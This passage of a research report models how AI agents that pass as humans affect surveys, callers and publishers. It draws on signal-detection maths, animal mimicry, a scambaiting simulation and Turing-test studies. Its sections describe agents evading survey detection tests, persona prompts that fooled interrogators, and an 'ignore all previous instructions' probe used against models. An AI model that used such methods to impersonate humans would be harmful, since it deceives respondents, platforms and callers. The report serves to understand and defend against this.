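The curve of AI scores peaks at 0, so a receiver with threshold c accepts a share Φ(−c) of the agents. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Setting Φ(−c) equal to k/b gives c = −z(k/b), where z is the inverse of Φ. The curve of human scores peaks at d', so receivers accept humans with probability

Φ(d' − c) = Φ(d' + z(k/b))

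The table shows the results for several cost ratios. The last column gives the discriminability at which receivers accept exactly half of the humans.

| k/b | Humans accepted at d' = 1 | At d' = 2 | At d' = 3 | d' needed to accept half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 69% | 93% | 99% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 76% | 96% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 37% | 75% | 2.3 |
| 0.0035 | 4.5% | 24% | 62% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 14% | 46% | 3.1 |

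When agents become cheaper but no more convincing, receivers accept fewer humans. At d' = 1, acceptance of humans drops from 69% to 4.5% as k/b falls from 0.31 to 0.0035. At d' = 3, receivers still accept 62% of humans when k/b is 0.0035. The last column is more encouraging, because the d' that receivers need grows slowly as k/b falls. When k/b falls from 0.01 to 0.001, d' has to rise by less than one standard deviation to compensate.

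The receiver's stakes, L and G, do not appear in the result, although they strongly influence the threshold when the share of AIs is fixed, because here the share adjusts. If people have more to lose and become warier, impersonation becomes less profitable and operators withdraw agents until the acceptance rate returns to k/b. A campaign that only tells people to be more suspicious would therefore lead to fewer agents and fewer successful frauds. Once operators had responded, genuine callers would be about as likely to get through as before.

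A countermeasure helps the humans only if it raises d' or k/b. Better evidence about who is calling raises d'. Anything that makes attempts more expensive or successes less profitable raises k/b, including a fee, a limit on accounts or the risk of a fine. Raising one can partly substitute for raising the other. Starting from d' = 1 and k/b = 0.0035, raising d' to 2 brings the share of humans accepted to 24%, and making attempts ten times as expensive brings it to 21%.

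### What happens if the assumptions fail

The result depends on free entry, meaning that anyone who sees a profit can add agents. If a website limits new accounts, entry stops while operators are still making a profit. AIs then stay rarer than the formula implies, and receivers can accept more humans. The amount there is to win may also be limited. If a thousand agents compete for the same hundred payments, the average gain per attempt falls, which raises k/b even without countermeasures.

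The calculation also assumes that receivers adjust their threshold optimally. Suppose they instead keep it at the midpoint between the two curves, however many agents there are. At d' = 1, they accept 69% of humans and 31% of AIs. If k/b is 0.0035, each attempt returns on average nearly 90 times its cost. Because receivers never become stricter, operators keep adding agents and the number of deceptions keeps growing, while humans are accepted at the same rate as before. If receivers are stricter than the optimum, they drive away more agents than the formula predicts, but they also refuse more humans.

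Finally, the calculation assumes that d' is fixed and that every operator has the same costs. Real operators can pay more for a more convincing agent, and they differ in what they want from a successful impersonation. Both points matter in online surveys, where figures are available for the costs on both sides.

### AI agents in paid surveys

Online survey companies pay people small sums for their answers, so an AI agent that passes as a human respondent can collect the money. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It took on a random age, income, education and home state for each trial and remembered its earlier answers. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to check attention. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of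 pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

Westwood put the cost of having an AI agent complete a survey at about $0.05, against a typical payment of $1.50. At that cost ratio, about 0.033, a survey company needs a d' of at least 1.8 to keep accepting most humans. If accepting an AI agent did as much harm as accepting a human did good, then with free entry about 70% to 85% of would-be respondents would be AI agents at any d' from 1 to 3. If the harm were ten times the good, the share would still be roughly 20% to 35%.

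Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on 211 people who answered in person and on a range of AI agents. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and few humans. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of them. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures may include people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and may miss agents that passed.

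A study that Prolific paid for found even less, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't examine its detection tool. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests scripted bots rather than language models. Some suspected bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for the money.

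The prediction and these findings differ partly because $0.05 pays only for the answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than lasting on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But Zhang and colleagues, who checked independently, also found that platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents. On those platforms, k includes the cost of enrolling, so it is higher than the price of running a language model.

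Agents were also easier to tell from humans than Westwood's 99.8% pass rate suggests. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the main experiments without the part of the system that imitates human typing and mouse movements, so the pass rate measures only the agent's answers. The best of the five effective tests in Zhang and colleagues' study examined typing, and none of the five was an attention check. When they gave commercial agents an improved version of Westwood's instructions, the tests caught every agent that worked without human help.

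One agent in the study escaped detection every time. Its designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. At that ratio of cost to benefit (k/b), nobody would run it for the money, even though it was almost certain to succeed. This is the clearest case of k/b protecting a receiver who can no longer tell agents from humans.

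However, it protects the receiver only against people who want the payment. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false respondents would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324. Anyone trying this would also need accounts that the pollster happened to sample, but b could be far more than a dollar for a political campaign or a foreign government.

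### Limits that fall on everyone

Survey researchers could make their tests harder, but Westwood warns that this may exclude people who have less education or whose first language isn't English. As *Public opinion trends in American society* points out, interviewing people in person makes AI respondents almost impossible. It also makes every genuine answer more expensive to collect.

Publishers face the same choice. In 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received so many machine-written stories that it stopped accepting new submissions. In terms of the threshold formula, it set its threshold so high that it refused every human too. It later reopened and said it had an adequate way of separating the two kinds of story, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*. According to the essay, editors and programs probably can't keep doing this,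 and outlets that want only human work will likely accept it only from authors they already trust. Such a policy would be hardest on unknown writers, who have no track record.

In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. The cap makes flooding the server harder, because anyone who wants to post twenty papers a month now needs ten accounts. But it doesn't show who or what wrote a paper, and it also prevents a careful scientist with three papers ready from posting them all in the same month.

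Submissions still rose in October, from 40,363 in September to 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported. That is weak evidence against the cap, because a cap on each submitter does not limit the number of submitters, and one month is too short to judge it by. Many of the papers also come from human scientists who use AI to write, so agents that pass as people account for only part of the surge at arXiv, if any of it. As with impersonation, when attempts take little effort, a receiver that cannot judge each one well will look for a way to ration them, and the rationing affects everybody.

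### Doubts about real people and real evidence

If people respond to fakes by raising their thresholds, they should also trust genuine humans less. An early experiment, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), tested something close to this with Airbnb host profiles. Participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that humans had. But when participants thought they were seeing a mixture, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. Cheap impersonation produces such a mixture. However, the experiment concerned who wrote the text, and participants had no reason to doubt that a human host existed.

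Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and those who were uncertain had less trust in news on social media. This evidence is indirect, because trusting news on social media differs from trusting the person on the other end of a call.

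When people believe that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend." The liar can benefit from it without making a fake or running an agent.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real political scandal, then read a made-up response from the politician involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising. This worked when participants had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen a video of it. The false claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

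The difference between text and video fits the threshold formula, in which beliefs about the frequency of fakes matter most when the evidence is weak. Viewers presumably thought video was hard to fake. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may already give less protection than it did then.

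## How imitation and detection change each other over time

The calculations so far treated discriminability (d') as fixed. In nature it changes, because mimics, receivers and originals evolve in response to each other, a process biologists call coevolution.

If flies look only slightly like wasps, birds eat the least convincing ones, so the survivors and their offspring look more like wasps. A bird that avoids everything striped now misses more meals, while birds that notice finer differences eat better and raise more young. These birds catch flies that earlier birds would have mistaken for wasps, so the remaining flies are even better mimics. Wasps that looked less like the flies would be harmed less by them, so selection could also make wasps look less like their mimics. Biologists call this chase-away selection.

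### Whether originals can get away

Mimics have an advantage over the species they copy. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013) explain in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* that a mimic often gains from any change that makes it more like the original. But the first wasps with a new pattern would be rare, and birds would not yet know that the pattern meant a sting. These wasps could lose more by giving up a familiar warning than they gained by no longer resembling the flies that mimic them. According to *Butterfly mimicry rings run in circles* (Sheikh et al., 2023), many observations of natural mimicry support the idea that mimics evolve toward the originals faster than the originals can evolve away.

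There is evidence for chase-away in aggressive mimicry, but the evidence in Batesian mimicry is mixed, according to *Why and how to apply Weber's Law to coevolution and mimicry* (Dixit, Caves and colleagues, 2021). Akcali, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2018) tested the hypothesis directly in *Coevolutionary arms races in Batesian mimicry*. Dixit and colleagues cite that study as an exception to the rule that selection favours originals that receivers can tell from deceptive mimics.

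Some of the best evidence in favour comes from the cuckoo finch and its host, the tawny-flanked prinia. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) reports the complexity of the markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs, laid in southern Zambia between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex markings, and differences in complexity help to predict which eggs prinias reject. Cuckoo finches should therefore evolve more complex markings that better match prinia eggs, while prinias should evolve even more complex markings that keep their eggs distinguishable.

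The eggs of both species became more complex. Eggs from 2012 to 2020 were about 16% more complex than eggs from 1970 to 2002, with no detectable difference between the species in how fast complexity rose. A statistical classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the newer ones to the right species. If the scores of each species formed bell curves of equal width, d' would be about 1.2 for the older eggs and 1.0 for the newer ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The finches' eggs had changed a good deal, but their complexity made them little or no harder to tell from the other species' eggs than before.

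The study is correlational, so something else could have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues consider predation and climate unlikely causes, because the main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and a warmer climate should favour eggs with fewer markings. The study was also too small to rule out a modest improvement in the finches' mimicry.

Prinias can escape and wasps mostly can't, probably partly because a prinia judges her own eggs. If she lays an unusual egg, she can learn what it looks like, so being unusual does her little harm. But a wasp with a new pattern depends on birds that have never seen it.

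Two relatives who agree on a code word are like the prinia, because they change the signal and learn its new meaning together. A bank clerk who adopts an odd phone manner to sound less like a machine is like the wasp, because customers have no reason to know what the oddness means. The same is true of people who change how they write to avoid suspicion.

Even a successful original may find it harder to stay distinguishable from its mimics over time. Under Weber's law, receivers judge differences in proportion to the size of what they compare. One extra spot on an egg stands out when the other eggs have five spots, but hardly does when they have 20. As prinia eggs become more complex, the absolute difference in complexity between them and the finches' eggs has to grow to remain equally noticeable. The Weber's Law paper therefore predicts that originals will often do better by becoming simpler.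 If human receivers work the same way, an agent's slips should be easier to notice in a short, plain exchange than in a long, rambling one.

### Why mimics stop short of perfection

If receivers keep removing the worst mimics, why do so many poor ones survive? Kikuchi and Pfennig sort 11 explanations into four groups. The resemblance may only look poor to humans, as with the hoverflies that fool birds. The mimic may be temporarily unable to improve, for example because it lacks suitable mutations or because the original keeps evolving away from it. A better resemblance may bring no further benefit. Or it may harm the mimic, for example by attracting predators that specialise in eating the original.

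The third explanation, relaxed selection, had the most support at the time, although biologists had studied only a few species thoroughly. It follows from the threshold formula. If attacking an original is very dangerous, or originals are common, a predator should avoid anything that might be one. Poor mimics then survive about as well as good ones, and selection for a closer match weakens.

An operator can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop improving an agent. Suppose a receiver's threshold is two standard deviations below the average agent's score. The receiver accepts 97.7% of agents, and an improvement of half a standard deviation raises that to 99.4%. If a success pays $1.50, as in the online surveys, the improvement is worth about 2.5 cents per attempt. If the threshold is at the average agent's score, the same improvement raises acceptance from 50% to 69% and is worth about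 29 cents per attempt. Lenient receivers should therefore face cruder agents than strict ones, even if operators could build better agents for both.

Evidence for relaxed selection includes an experiment in which Pike and Burman (2023) asked volunteers to distinguish artificial originals from artificial mimics (*Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*). Volunteers who "attacked" an original received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results were consistent with the prediction that poorer mimics are protected when attacking an original has worse consequences.

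*Snake Imitators Persist*, in The Scientist, describes a natural experiment in the Carolina Sandhills that supports the same conclusion. Coral snakes disappeared from the area in the 1960s, and over about 15 to 20 snake generations the local scarlet kingsnakes came to resemble them more closely, although Akcali and Pfennig had expected the resemblance to fade. Predators avoided even poor imitations while coral snakes were common. Once coral snakes were rare, approaching a poor imitation became less risky, so mainly the best mimics survived to breed. We should expect something similar if AI agents become more common relative to humans. Receivers will become stricter, crude agents will no longer be worth using, and the agents still in use will be more convincing on average.

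The traits that receivers use also matter. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Taylor and colleagues blended three-dimensional images of real flies and wasps, printed the resulting insects in full colour and tested how predators responded. This let them measure how well mimics would do at degrees of resemblance not found in any living species. Birds learned to use subtle differences to tell the insects apart, but they were better at using colour and size than pattern and shape. Some invertebrate predators, including crab spiders and mantises, were worse at telling them apart. A closer match in colour would therefore protect a fly from birds more than an equally large improvement in shape, but both may matter little where the main predators are spiders.

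The experiment also counts against one of the trade-off explanations, that a mimic can do well by looking a little like several originals at once. Taylor and colleagues found that these intermediate mimics gained no special protection.

*Predator Cognition Permits Imperfect Coral Snake Mimicry* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2010) proposed that predators may be unable to use every visible difference between coral snakes and their mimics. A difference that no receiver uses can last indefinitely because nothing selects against it. So a lasting tell in AI agents is weak evidence that agents cannot lose it, since it may be that nobody has yet refused an agent because of it. Once a website or a bank begins to use the tell, operators have a reason to remove it, and the tells that receivers rely on most should disappear first. Others may remain because removing them would cost more than it earned, as it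 did for the survey-taking agent that escaped every test.

### The arms race in the nest

Cuckoos and their hosts show how far imitation and detection can drive each other's evolution. At first, a host accepts any egg in its nest, so the cuckoo's eggs don't need to look like the host's. If parasitism is common enough, hosts that reject odd eggs raise more young. Cuckoos then evolve eggs that resemble the host's, and the host's mistakes in telling the eggs apart begin to limit its defence, as they do for reed warblers.

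Prinias can reject cuckoo finch eggs more accurately because each female's eggs have their own colours and markings, which work as a signature. According to Dixit and colleagues, cuckoo finches lay without regard to the markings on the eggs already in the nest, so any one of their eggs is a poor match for most prinia clutches. Prinias often take one to four days to throw out a poorly matched egg.

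A simple calculation shows why signatures are so effective. Suppose prinia eggs come in n equally common types, and each female knows her own type and rejects every other. Prinias then never reject their own eggs, while a finch that copies one type perfectly but picks nests at random gets its egg accepted in one nest out of n. Better copying of that type can't raise this rate, because the copy is already perfect. As the last section showed, impersonation stops being worthwhile when the acceptance rate falls below the cost ratio, k/b, which here happens when n is larger than b/k. About 30 types would be enough at the survey cost ratio of 0.033, and about 290 at 0.0035.

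But this works only if the mimic cannot see the signature before copying it. An AI agent often can, because people leave samples of their voice and writing in public. To protect humans in the same way, a signature must depend on something an observer cannot copy, as credentials are meant to. A signature also tests whether someone is a particular person, which is narrower than testing whether they are human. Similarly, a prinia checks whether an egg is her own, and would reject another prinia's egg too if it looked different.

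Some hosts have evolved a defence that works after the eggs hatch. Langmore and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, are easily fooled by the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. But the fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone chick of this cuckoo, and all nests with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo.

Many hosts don't reject cuckoo chicks, even though the chicks often look nothing like their own. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because learning to recognize chicks is risky. If a host learns from its first brood and that brood is a cuckoo, the cuckoo has usually evicted all the other chicks, so the host would learn to accept only cuckoos and reject its own young for the rest of its life. Learning from eggs is safer because the host's own eggs are normally still there beside the parasite's. People who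 learn what a human caller sounds like from a mixture of humans and undisclosed agents face a milder form of this problem. The more of their early examples are agents, the less their idea of a normal caller will help them tell the two apart.

### A simulated race between scammers and decoys

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a race in which AI systems can play both sides. In scambaiting, someone poses as a victim to waste a scammer's time and get useful details, such as the bank accounts the scammer uses to move money. The AI baiter is the mimic, real victims are the originals and the scammer is the receiver. The scammer wants to keep talking to real victims and drop baiters before revealing an account.

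In each turn, the scammer sees a sign that is reassuring, ambiguous or suspicious, and updates its belief using Bayes' rule. At the starting values, a baiter gives a suspicious sign 30% of the time and a victim 5%. If the scammer is 70% sure it has found a victim, one suspicious sign reduces this to 28%. When the baiter's mimicry is halfway to perfect, it gives suspicious signs only 17.5% of the time, and one sign reduces the scammer's confidence less, from 70% to 40%. Better mimicry therefore helps the baiter both by making suspicious signs rarer and by making each one weaker evidence.

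The simulation varied mimicry and detection separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of conversations with a baiter in which the baiter obtained account details.

| Mimicry | Detection | Baiters that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 51.8% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.7% |

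Satyam and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the race favours the baiter when both sides improve at the same pace. In the three rows they describe as equal improvement (the fifth to seventh in the table), mimicry is always higher than detection. The scales also have no common unit, so a rise of 0.25 in mimicry might take much less or much more effort than the same rise in detection. We can conclude only that each side gains when it alone improves, and that in this model mimicry keeps some of its value even against the best detection.

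Raising "detection" in the model makes baiters give more suspicious signs and victims give more reassuring ones, whether or not the scammer does anything differently. The setting therefore combines receivers getting better at telling the two apart with something like chase-away, in which originals become more distinct from their mimics. But real victims do not try to look different from baiters, and the model gives them no strategy of their own.

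Two other results carry over better because they depend less on the scales. When the share of baiters among the scammer's targets rose from 5% to 80%, scammers abandoned 77.6% of conversations, up from under 1%, and the success rate per baiter fell from 39.4% to 3.5%. The total number of successes rose and then fell, peaking at about 81 per 1,000 contacts when 45% of targets were baiters. The threshold formula produces the same rise and fall as AI callers become more common.

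In the second result, baiters that pressed for account details succeeded more than twice as often as cautious ones when detection was at 0 (22.9% against 9.9%), but hardly more often when detection reached 0.25 (9.7% against 9.4%). Pressing for details was the clearest sign of a baiter. A fraudulent agent has a similar weakness, because it eventually has to ask for money to get what it wants. Even if it sounds exactly like a grandson, the receiver can check that request.

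These results come from a simulation, not from observing a real arms race. The researchers based the model's structure on more than 2,600 real conversations with scammers and fitted two of its costs to them. They chose the probabilities of the signs and the levels of mimicry and detection themselves, then worked out the best strategies at each combination of levels. The simulation therefore compares possible states of a race, but doesn't show how quickly either side would move between them or what each improvement would cost.

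### How such races end, and which ending fits AI

In a 2011 review of cuckoos and cuckoo-like insects, Kilner and Langmore described four common outcomes for hosts. Some hosts resist successfully, and some build up several lines of defence, as the fairy-wrens have begun to do. Others accept the parasite, and still others tolerate it by changing how they breed to reduce the harm from each attack.

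An arms race can also continue without a winner, as it has so far between prinias and cuckoo finches, or it can cycle. When a host becomes too well defended to be worth attacking, the parasite moves to another species, and the first host slowly loses its defences until it is worth attacking again. In 2005, Lahti found evidence for this loss of defences in village weavers that people had taken to islands without cuckoos. Their eggs had become less individually distinctive.

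For AI agents, the answer depends largely on how quickly each side can change. The prinias took decades to make their eggs about 16% more complex, but the finches changed no faster. With AI agents, the human voice stays the same while engineers keep updating the mimic. If only the mimic changes, its imitation improves until further accuracy no longer benefits it. A lasting balance like the one between prinias and finches is therefore unlikely for the unintended tells in an agent's voice, writing or behaviour.

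Frisch and colleagues are more inclined to expect an endless contest. They divide it into three steps: something new appears, one party adapts to it, and another party adapts to that adaptation. Their example begins in 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee won the fourth game with an equally surprising 78th move, and amateurs later learned to beat similar programs. Frisch and colleagues expect the same pattern when governments require watermarks on AI output and hackers learn to strip and forge them. They suggest that such races may end in a continuous stalemate.

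The Go games were real, but the watermark story is a thought experiment with no data or formal model behind it. The games are also an imperfect guide, because Lee still lost the series and the amateurs relied on a weakness that another AI system had found. More importantly, Go players don't have to work out who is human. The games show that people can adapt quickly with the help of tools, but they give no reason to think that each side will always catch up with the other.

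Cycles are more plausible where receivers use automated detectors. A new detector catches many agents, operators remove the trait it relies on, and detection gets worse until someone finds another tell. Unlike a cuckoo's host, a website can keep its old detectors running at little cost, which would stop operators from going back to their cheapest agents. Each round would then raise operators' costs slightly, even though no single tell kept working.

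If an agent does little harm, such as a sales bot that gives good advice, people may stop resisting it, much as some host birds accept a parasite's eggs. This outcome would fail this report's test of distinguishability because undisclosed agents would go unchallenged.

When the stakes are high, the most suitable defence is one at another stage. Some survey platforms already have one at enrolment, and a bank can check the account receiving a payment. Fairy-wrens evolved their second defence after cuckoos got past the first, but people can add one before the first fails. However, each extra check takes time from every genuine caller.

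## How well unaided people recognise AI in conversation, voice and image

The easiest check on a caller is to talk to them and form an opinion. Many people have no other check, so it matters how high a d' they can reach unaided. Researchers have measured this repeatedly, and the results range from worse than guessing to fairly good.

### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to identify the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from the survey platform Prolific. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing. A typical game contained eight messages.

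In 254 of the games, the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, and interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions, which were to play a slightly nerdy, very relaxed 19-year-old who doesn't try hard to convince anyone of being human. The model also had to leave out apostrophes and final full stops and keep most replies under five words.

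Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, even though it was still prompted to pass as human. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 56% with the persona and 38% without. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a crude machine. They mostly could, and ELIZA won 23% of its games. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought no AI would be so rude.

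To convert these percentages into discriminability, suppose the interrogator picks whichever witness seems more human. Both impressions vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, and

d' = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time. Since z(0.27) is about −0.61, d' was about −0.87.

A negative d' means interrogators perceived a difference between agents and humans but drew the wrong conclusion from it. On their own scale of how human someone seems, the average agent scored 0.87 standard deviations above the average human. A receiver who used that scale and accepted half of all humans would accept 81% of the agents, and at any other threshold would still accept a larger share of agents than of humans.

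An interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained usable evidence. The bumblebees studied by Russell and colleagues made a similar mistake when they first preferred the begonia flowers without pollen. But the bees found out at each flower whether it held pollen, whereas Jones and Bergen gave interrogators no feedback between rounds. Reversing every choice wouldn't work for long anyway, because an operator could switch to another persona.

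Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific participants, who all had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games (a d' of about −0.3), and Llama won 56%. Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific participants, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

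### What interrogators tried

In 61% of the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk, for example about the witness's job or day. In half the games, they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tested the witness's sense of humour. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had expected.

The most popular approaches were not the most successful. Questions about the weather or human experiences did worst, and Jones and Bergen point out that models' training data includes a great deal about what it feels like to be in love. Interrogators did best when they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. The tactics may not fully explain this success, because the people who thought of them may have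 been better judges anyway. They are also awkward to use outside a game, since a real bank clerk who hears nonsense may hang up.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a witness answered questions, or on something the witness didn't know. To pass as human, a language model has to feign ignorance of most subjects.

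Style was an even worse guide in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better than Americans because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. Each of their 36 participants questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT and three were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of those who decided could be from about 35% to 67%.

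The judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in the other six. In earlier research with human impostors, language had been the most accurate cue, because outsiders get the local idiom wrong. The Finnish judges applied the same rule to a machine, which does not have that difficulty. They did slightly better when they judged by memories, tastes and feelings, which conflicts with what Jones and Bergen found about human experiences. Judging by what language models can and cannot do may have worked better still, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

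The Finnish test also bears on how much skill an operator needs. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. In the Finnish test, however, the model proposed its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it, asked for a suitable prompt and used what it proposed, which included incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional forgetfulness. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This may have helped the model, but an operator could easily tell an agent to keep its answers short.

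### Why people did better elsewhere

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and several AI agents in anonymous three-minute chats, four participants at a time. Everyone then named the participants they thought were human, and the people's answers were 72% accurate.

The 72% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. People picked out 66% of the humans, but only half of the guests they picked were human. If these figures describe judgements of individual guests, about 28% of the guests were human, so calling every guest a machine would have been just as accurate. Read this way, the figures also imply that people accepted about a quarter of the agents as human, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Di Maio and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which an answer had to name every human and nobody else, but the three figures are hard to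 reconcile with it.

That is still much better than the result of the three-party test. The agents ran on small open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and they had flaws that a careful operator would fix. Their messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which averaged 5.3 words. They also made about half as many spelling mistakes as the humans.

Speech gives people more cues than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked 397 listeners to judge these recordings, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, alongside conversations between humans. Listeners were right 73% of the time. They judged 70% of the human speakers to be human but only 16% of the voice systems, which gives a d' of about 1.5. When text-to-speech programs read out a scripted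 conversation, listeners judged 36% of the artificial speakers to be human, and d' fell to about 0.9.

Raters who scored the recordings in detail judged the voice systems close to humans on logic, memory and pronunciation, but weaker in delivery. The systems spoke with overly regular rhythm and intonation and put too little stress on important words. They seldom said "um" or took an audible breath, and they agreed, apologised and thanked people too much.

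It is hard to tell from this experiment how well people would do on a live call. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed the delay that often gives voice agents away, and listeners couldn't ask the speaker anything.

People can also come across AI agents talking to each other. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a model. They identified the real one 61% of the time overall, 56% when the other was written by Llama 3 70B and 66% when it was written by GPT-4o. The models had no personas, only simple instructions to write like Reddit users.

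| Study | AI system | What people did | Correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | Chatted for up to 5 minutes | 27% | −0.9 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | Chatted for 15 minutes | 41% | −0.3 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own prompt | Asked questions for 30–100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided | about 0 |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B | Read discussions | 61% | 0.4 |
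| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | Chatted for up to 5 minutes | 64% | 0.5 |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Small open models | Chatted in groups for 3 minutes | 72% | 1.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Nine voice systems | Listened to short recordings | 73% | 1.5 |

The time available explains little of this spread. Finns who had half an hour or more performed near chance, while listeners with a minute of audio did well. Prompting matters much more, as the two GPT-4.5 rows show. Without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, so a better model does not necessarily imitate people better.

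The setting also determines which clues people can use. Jones and Bergen delayed each reply according to its length, and the Finnish platform displayed both answers at once, so judges could not identify the machine by its speed. In the Turing Hotel, the number of messages was a possible clue because the agents were free to talk too much. They sent about 3.5 times as many messages each as the humans did.

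We can use these values in the earlier calculation, where operators add agents until it is no longer profitable. With a d' of 1.5, receivers keep accepting at least half of all humans as long as an attempt costs at least 7% of what a success earns. With a d' of 0, an attempt would have to cost at least half of what a success earns, and automated text messages are unlikely to cost that much.

Everyday accuracy is probably lower than the table suggests, because everyone in these studies knew they were looking for machines. Someone who answers the phone at home usually isn't looking for one.

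### AI systems as judges

The first tests of whether AI can judge conversations better than people had discouraging results. In the Turing Hotel, both people and AI agents had to identify the humans, and the agents were 47% accurate, compared with 72% for people. Li and colleagues gave their recordings to nine general-purpose AI models, which averaged 45%.

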